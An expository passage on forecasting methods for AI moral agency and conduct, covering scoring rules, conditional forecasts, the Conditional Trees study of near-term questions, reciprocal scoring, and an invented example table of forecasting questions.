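The Brier score is less effective at penalising overconfidence about rare events. If a full moral agent appeared, a sceptic who had given it a 1% chance would score 0.98, and one who had given it 0.1% would score 0.998. When missing a rare event would be disastrous, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The sceptics would then score 4.6 and 6.9, and anyone who had said 0% would score infinitely badly.

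### Conditional forecasts

Two people can agree on how likely AI is to meet a standard, but for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gave North Korea a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survived, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power in ten years. Another forecaster swapped the two numbers. Both arrived at an 18% chance of a nuclear North Korea, but once they learned that the country had survived, the first should have moved to 90% and the second to 20%.

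Stating the conditions makes such differences visible and helps people who can affect the outcome. For example, Ruth's 50% for practical competence might be the average of a 65% chance if leading developers refuse to release agents that fail a strict conduct test and a 35% chance if they don't, with both policies equally likely. Those two figures are more useful to a regulator than the 50% alone.

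The policy may not cause the whole difference between 65% and 35%. Developers might adopt a strict test because they have already found an easy way to pass it, in which case good conduct would have been likely anyway. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if developers never adopt the test, nobody will find out whether 65% was a good estimate.

### Near-term questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would change a long-range estimate, in their case the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

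A question is informative on average only if its answer is uncertain and would make a difference, so asking about a major event that almost certainly won't happen has little value. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but the best question overall scored only about 6% of the maximum. These scores also rely on eight superforecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds, and people may not update as they expect to.

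The same method could work for practical competence. In this invented example, a forecaster starts with a 50% forecast for 2035 and considers three questions that will have answers by the end of 2028. The last column gives the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score from knowing each answer.

| Question | Chance of yes | 2035 estimate if yes | 2035 estimate if no | Expected improvement |
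|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an agent stay within its permissions in 99% of new tasks that tempt it to exceed them? | 40% | 80% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Will a leading developer release a model that is less honest about its work than the one it replaces? | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.01 |
| Will a good journal accept an ethics article written by AI? | 50% | 51% | 49% | 0.0001 |

The journal article would probably get the most attention, but this forecaster would learn almost nothing about conduct from it. The question about permissions is much more useful, although a yes would justify a smaller increase if developers had trained systems on that kind of task.

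Few near-term questions are useful for forecasting full moral agency, at least for people who think it requires consciousness. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. This method can give them a score within weeks, but it can also reward a whole group for sharing the same mistake.

Predicting colleagues' forecasts isn't easy either. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to guess their own professional group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040. The philosophers and other academics guessed 33% on average, close to their actual median of 35%. The AI research and policy experts guessed 32%, but their actual median was 50%.
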